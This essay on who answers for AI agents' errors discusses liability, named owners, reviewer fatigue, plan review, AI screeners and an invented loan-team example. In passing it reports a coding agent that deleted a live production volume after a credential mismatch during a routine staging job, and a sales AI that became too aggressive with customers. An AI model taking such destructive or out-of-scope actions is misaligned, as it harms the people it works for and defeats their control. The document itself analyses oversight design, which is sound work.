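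The difficulty with holding providers liable is that they do not decide how customers use their products. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* imagines a start-up that builds a sales agent on another company's language model. A struggling business buys it, and after a bad quarter the managers tell their human and AI salespeople to be more aggressive. In a small fraction of tens of thousands of conversations, the AI is too aggressive. The model's maker, the start-up and the managers all contributed, but holding the model's maker liable would do little to restrain the managers who gave the order.

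The same objection applies to PocketOS, where "the provider" could mean Anthropic, Anysphere or Railway. If one of them had to pay for everything, PocketOS would have less reason to protect its tokens. But this supports dividing liability, as the Tesla jury did between a driver and a manufacturer.

*Acting with AI* (2026) suggests a more flexible approach. It distinguishes between using an AI as a tool, planning with it, and cases where the AI drifts from its assignment. Liability would depend on who had control, what they authorised, and what they could foresee. A manager who orders aggressive selling has authorised some of what follows. Crane had authorised a routine job in a test environment, so the case for holding the providers liable is stronger in that case. This approach is fairer than a fixed rule, but slower and more expensive because courts would need detailed evidence to draw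 these distinctions.

### Which person inside the company?

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt without needing to name anyone who had written, tested or approved the chatbot's answers. Claims about products and contracts likewise end with an order against a company. When an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness, the claimant does identify someone who made a mistake, but that is likely to be the employee who clicked "approve", not the manager who gave her hundreds of requests a day. The AI Act comes closer to making individuals accountable, since a deployer must assign people to oversee a high-risk system. But it does not make those people answer to the public for the system's errors, or settle which executive should answer if the overseers lacked the time to do the job.

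Criminal law can punish an individual without punishing the company. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber in 2019, but the safety driver was charged, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but also that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their complacency with automation. Uber settled with the victim's family. Only the driver was convicted, which fits Elish's account of the moral crumple zone even though the driver was at fault.

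British financial regulation shows that the law can require firms to name a more suitable person in advance. Banks and many other financial firms must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The penalty does not compensate customers, and people can disagree about which steps are "reasonable". But a lender under such a rule would have to decide which senior manager is responsible for its lending systems before a supplier changes one of them.

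## What working arrangements keep someone able to answer for the outcome?

Management advisers often tell companies to put a person's name beside each AI agent or important decision, much as British regulators require of banks. Emma Wiles, who ran the experiment on AI "employees", puts it this way in PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone*: "Every agent is owned by a person." The advice would have helped the lender, where nobody had decided whether Carla should pass on a release note. But writing down a name is easy, and if that person cannot stop the agent, see its evidence or find time to review it, the company has only chosen a scapegoat in advance.

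### One name or a whole system

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Of the 29 who responded, 55 percent agreed, 17 percent strongly agreed, 10 percent were neutral and 17 percent disagreed or strongly disagreed, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, who was with the majority, described the failure as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, and Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought this treatment might be fine when the stakes are low.

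Nobody asked the panel whether every agent needs a named owner, so its vote does not settle that question. The write-up of the results makes its own recommendation that companies name a human accountable for every decision. It also recommends governing the whole system, including the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided what it would be used for. SmarterArticles points out that these two recommendations are in tension in practice. A company can name a person far more easily than it can govern a system well, and a court or a newspaper will look for the name first.

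In *Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner*, the advisers Minard and Mellendorf (2026) argue that looking for a single owner is misguided and that only distributed accountability works, as long as it is explicit and enforced. They are writing about all the risks that AI creates across a company, which no one person could know well enough to answer for. An applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her loan is asking about one decision, and "everyone is accountable" would be a poor answer to her question.

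McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* recommends that, where people lead the work and use agents to help, the user should answer for the output and somebody else for how the agent was configured, tuned and trained. At the lender, Ana would answer for approving a particular loan, and whoever looks after the agent would answer for the lost comparison with tax records. Naming both people is more useful than naming one because they can do different things about the error. This is a consultancy's advice, though, and nobody has tested whether companies that follow it make fewer mistakes or explain them better.

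### What the named person needs

A person can answer for an agent's work only if they have the power to stop it, access to the evidence, and enough skill and time to judge that evidence.

A UK parliamentary committee warned in September 2026 that "the mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, agrees and adds that a reviewer needs both permission and practical power to act in the time available. A banker, for example, may have permission to overrule a system but lack the practical power to do so because each override requires an afternoon of paperwork.

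A named person's power is also limited to her own company's agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of system: those in which one organisation governs every agent, those in which several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments with no governing authority. In the second and third kinds, she can switch off her own company's agent but not the other organisation's agent it is dealing with.

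The organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs, according to Piernot in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*. A lender, for example, has the loan file, but its supplier may have the only record of which databases the agent consulted. The lender can demand that record in the contract, and has far more leverage before it signs than after a loan goes wrong. A reviewer may also see only the evidence an agent has selected. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a credit officer who makes the final decision after an AI has ranked the options and filtered the evidence.

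When competent reviewers overrule an AI, they can be right most of the time. Radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2 percent of more than 32,000 scans and were right nearly nine times in ten, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026). That success rate doesn't count the AI mistakes they accepted in the other 98 percent of scans, so they may have overruled it too seldom.

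Overseers also lose competence without practice. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise their own fatigue and give them work that keeps up their skills. A field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, summarised by SmarterArticles, found that employees had to defend AI decisions they had not made. Explaining a decision tended to push them into accepting it, unless they also learned something from the conversations in which they explained it.

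Whether someone has enough time depends mostly on how many decisions they must make and how many hours they have. An officer with five hours a day for 100 decisions has three minutes for each, whatever the company's policy on careful review. Crane had full authority at PocketOS and knew his systems well, but he did not know what the token could do, and the deletion took nine seconds.

### Answering for the method or for the result

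A person who meets all four conditions may still not use them. Employers hope people will be careful if they have to answer for the work. They can ask people to justify either how they made a decision or how it turned out.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the psychological experiments and found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under specific conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify themselves. Their audience needs to be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how they decided than about a particular result. People also need to be unaware of the audience's views, or they tend to say what it wants to hear. A loan officer who knows her manager wants more approvals will probably look for reasons to approve.

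*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested how accountability affects people's errors when they work with automation. Students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. Those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than those who were not accountable.

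In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance (*Automation Bias*, 1998). Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so an employer can't assume that adding accountability to a job description will produce either.

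Holding people accountable for results has advantages when they learn the results quickly. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than 1,000 people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. People held accountable for their accuracy made better forecasts than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for reasoning made people better at sharing knowledge that helped others. Combining the two gave some of both benefits.

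None of these experiments involved AI agents, so they indicate how people tend to behave but not how large any effect would be in a mixed team. They still suggest that different kinds of work need different rules. A software team usually learns within days whether a release has failed, so it can sensibly answer for results as well as methods. A loan may take years to go bad, and a lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. Loan officers judged only by defaults would also learn to refuse any doubtful applicant.

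### Reviewing the plan

Reviewing one plan takes less attention than approving 50 commands, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. But most of those rejections may be about taste, so an employer cannot infer from them how many accidents plan review prevents.

However, an approved plan covers only what the agent expects to do. Experienced developers use a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later behaviour, according to a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite. At PocketOS, the harmful step came after the agent met an unexpected credential mismatch, and a plan for a routine job in the staging environment is unlikely to have mentioned deleting a live volume. Plan review therefore also needs software that stops the agent when it needs a tool, password or system that the plan did not name. The person who approves the plan can then answer for its contents,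 and whoever set the agent's permissions can answer for anything it was able to do beyond the plan.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People agree with an AI more readily if they see its answer before forming their own, which is one of the biases Mitchell and colleagues list. An employer can have people form their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 people working with help from an AI, comparing ordinary explanations with three designs that forced people to think, one of which made them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs reduced over-deference, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

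This is direct evidence about people and AI, although the AI gave advice on a single question and did not act. Cymek's finding that human inspectors kept up their effort when they could not see a partner's marks supports the same conclusion. The reviewer has to do the job again from the beginning, so a company that did this for every case would save no labour by using an agent. Reviewing this way makes more sense for a sample, or for the few decisions that are hard to undo. It works poorly for a long piece of agent work such as a large program, where no reviewer could produce an independent version to compare.

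### Planting errors

Reviewers who rarely see errors tend to miss them. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tested several ways to help people find rare targets in images. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback worked, and people kept searching well after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

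Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found a related result with older automation in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but still not completely.

Planting errors in a mixed team's work gives reviewers practice and lets the employer measure how many errors they catch. If an employer plants 20 errors and a reviewer finds 12, the best estimate of her catch rate is 60 percent, though with so few errors the true rate could easily be from about 40 to 80 percent. Planting errors takes time from skilled staff, and somebody must make sure that nobody pays out a fake loan or releases a fake defect. Reviewers may also resent the test as a trap, particularly if the employer uses the scores to punish them. The test covers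 only the kinds of error that its designer has thought of.

### Letting an AI screen the routine work

An AI reviewer can decide which actions a person needs to see. Turan found that his AI screener could catch every dangerous action only by also sending the person practically all the safe ones. Anyone who uses such a screener therefore accepts that some dangerous actions will go ahead without a person seeing them.

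The person's own capacity mattered just as much in his simulation.

| Reviews before the person tires | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the person sees everything | Dangerous actions that go ahead with the best setting of the screener |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 56% |
| 25 | 57% | 42% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |

Without any screening, doubling the reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 cut failures from 57 to 39 percent, a slightly larger reduction than the screener achieved by itself. A second reviewer or a shorter shift might have a similar effect in practice, though the fatigue in the simulation is an assumption. Anthropic's comparison of its classifier with paid testers is better evidence that an AI can catch dangerous commands that people approve.

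The person who chose the screener's setting can fairly answer for its misses, but the reviewer who approves the remaining actions cannot, because the misses never reached them. Whoever chose the setting should have to write down how many misses they expect, on what evidence, and why that number is acceptable. Without that record, the reviewer's name is the only one in the log, and an investigator will start with the reviewer, who had no chance to see the error. The screener's developer should answer for whether its published error rates are accurate.

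### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers who study robots and drones use two times to estimate how many machines one operator can handle. Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. The estimate is (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1. If a coding agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one developer could supervise 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents.

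The formula overestimates capacity. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time that simulated drones spent waiting, mainly because the operator had lost track of the situation. This reduced estimated capacity by up to 67 percent, and by 36 percent even in a highly automated system where operators stepped in only for exceptions. The same reductions would leave the developer with between one and three agents instead of five.

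Those percentages for drones shouldn't be applied to coding agents, but the formula shows what a limit depends on. An agent that can delete a database in nine seconds has a neglect time of nearly zero, however well it usually behaves. If it works in a copy of the system where every change is reversible, its neglect time may be hours. So a company can let one person supervise more agents by restricting what the agents can do. A fixed limit, such as ten agents per employee, ignores this difference and will leave some agents idle while they wait for a person.

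### Keeping a register

All these arrangements depend on somebody knowing which agents the company has. Bain's *Agentic AI Governance Risk and Controls for Business Leaders* recommends a central register that records each agent's permissions, degree of autonomy, owner, lifecycle stage and permitted models, including agents still in development. The lender also needed to record who relies on each function. Carla could then have looked up the tax comparison and seen that Ana and Ben relied on it. A register is easy to start but tedious to maintain, because prompts, data sources and shared tools keep changing, and an out-of-date entry can mislead people more than a missing one.

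The register should probably not list agents as staff, although the evidence for this is weaker than BCG's summary of the Wiles experiment suggests. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The clear effect was among managers whose organisations already had "AI employees". Those who believed that an AI team member called Alex-3 had produced the documents monitored them 16 percent less intensively than those who believed an unnamed tool had, and relied more on other people to review the work. A result from one subgroup can easily be a fluke, but a company loses nothing by writing "tool" and adding the owner's name.

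The arrangements differ a good deal in how well anyone has tested them.

| Arrangement | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for the method | Students and pilots with older automation, forecasters without AI | Time spent on explanations |
| Reviewing plans | Usage records of a coding agent | The agent may leave the plan |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | People with an AI adviser, pairs of people | The reviewer repeats the work |
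| Planted errors | Image searches, older automation | Skilled time, and only familiar faults |
| AI screening | A test with dangerous commands, a simulation | No human sees what the screener passes |
| A limit on agents per person | Simulated drones | Idle agents or more staff |
| A register | Consultants' advice | Constant upkeep |

### A loan team from start to finish

In this invented example, a larger version of the lender receives 1,000 applications a month, or 50 each working day. Its loan team has two officers (Ana and Leo), a manager (Mei) and three AI agents.

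The first agent, the reader, extracts the figures from each application, compares payslips with tax records and writes a summary. The second, the scorer, estimates the chance of repayment and recommends a decision. The third, the screener, checks the summary against the application form and the payslips. It approves small, clear loans within limits Mei has set, and the money goes out on the next working day so that someone can still stop it. It sends everything else to an officer, including every application the scorer recommends refusing.

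In a normal month, 200 applications go to the officers, who also review 50 randomly chosen routine approvals. Ben, who still runs compliance and works outside the team, submits one fake application with a forged payslip every working day, or 20 a month. A proper review takes 40 minutes, so these 270 reviews take 180 hours. Ana and Leo each have five hours a day for this, or 200 hours a month between them, which leaves 20 hours for difficult cases.

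Each case belongs to one officer, who opens the documents, writes a provisional decision and only then sees the scorer's recommendation. She decides alone, since a shared decision could leave two people or nobody responsible. Every month, Mei asks the officers to explain 20 of their decisions, whether or not they followed the scorer.

| Matter | Who decides | Who checks | Who can stop it | Who answers |
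|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine approval | Screener, within Mei's limits | Officers, on 50 cases a month | Either officer or Mei | Mei |
| Any other application | The assigned officer | Mei, on 20 cases a month | Mei, before payment | The assigned officer |
| Appeal against a refusal | The other officer | Mei | – | The other officer |
| New version of an agent | Mei | Ben, with fake applications | Either officer or Ben | Mei |
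| Staffing and the screener's limits | The lender's director | Ben, from the monthly workload | The director | The director |

Mei proposes the limits and the director approves them. An officer can pause the routine approvals without asking anyone, but only Mei can restart them. The lender accepts some needless pauses so that officers can stop approvals quickly.

### The update, again

On 1 June, the supplier installs a version of the reader that no longer consults the tax records. If the release note mentions the change, Carla looks up the function in the register and tells Mei, who refuses the new version. But the note may not mention it.

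The reader's summaries look the same as before, and the screener flags nothing because a forged payslip matches the application form. That day Ben's fake application goes through as a routine approval. He sees this in the evening, and Leo pauses routine approvals the next morning, before the money goes out. By then, about 40 real loans have also passed. If one application in 100 contains a forgery, probably none of the 40 does. The two officers can review them all in just under three days if they put their other cases aside.

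The random sample would have been much slower. A month's sample of 50 cases would have had only about a 40 percent chance of including a forgery (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), although the officers might have noticed the missing tax query sooner.

Mei answers for the lapse even though the supplier caused it. This is fair because she could have refused the version, knew from the register what the reader was supposed to do, and had a test that would reveal a failure. She can tell the director which loans were affected and what she has done about them. The contract determines whether the supplier owes the lender anything.

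### A letter nobody saw

In September, a nurse on parental leave applies for a loan. Her recent payslips show low pay, but she encloses a letter from her hospital confirming that she will return to full pay next month. The reader files the letter under "correspondence" and does not show it to the officers. The scorer recommends refusal, so the screener sends the case to Ana.

Ana follows the procedure. She spends 40 minutes on the documents, decides the income is too low, and then finds that the scorer's result matches hers, which makes her more confident. The nurse appeals without mentioning the letter because she assumes the lender has read it. Leo looks at the same display and reaches the same decision. When the case turns up in Mei's monthly sample, Ana explains her reasoning well.

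Every check in the table took place, but none was independent of the reader, because everyone relied on what it had displayed. Ben's fake applications all contained forgeries that the team should catch, so they tested whether the team would approve bad loans but not whether it would refuse good ones. Loan results won't reveal this error either, because the lender will not find out that the nurse would have repaid.

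According to the table, Ana answers for the refusal. She had the power to approve, the competence and the time, but she didn't have the letter, so her name on the decision puts her in the moral crumple zone. Mei owns the reader and should answer for what it left out, but nobody will ask her about it until someone notices the omission.

The nurse is best placed to notice. If the refusal listed every document the officer had considered, she could see that the letter was missing and write back. Ben could also submit some sound applications with an unusual document that ought to change the decision. Both changes would help, but the first works only if applicants read the list and reply, and the second only if Ben thinks of the right document.

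The design also depends on a steady workload. If applications rose by half, 300 would go to the officers each month. The sample and Ben's fakes would bring the total to 370 reviews, which would take about 247 hours at 40 minutes each. With 200 hours, the officers would have to cut each review to about 32 minutes. Mei could avoid this by asking for looser limits on the screener, but then more loans would go out without an officer seeing them. That is why the table lists the decision as the director's, who can also hire a third officer or turn business away.
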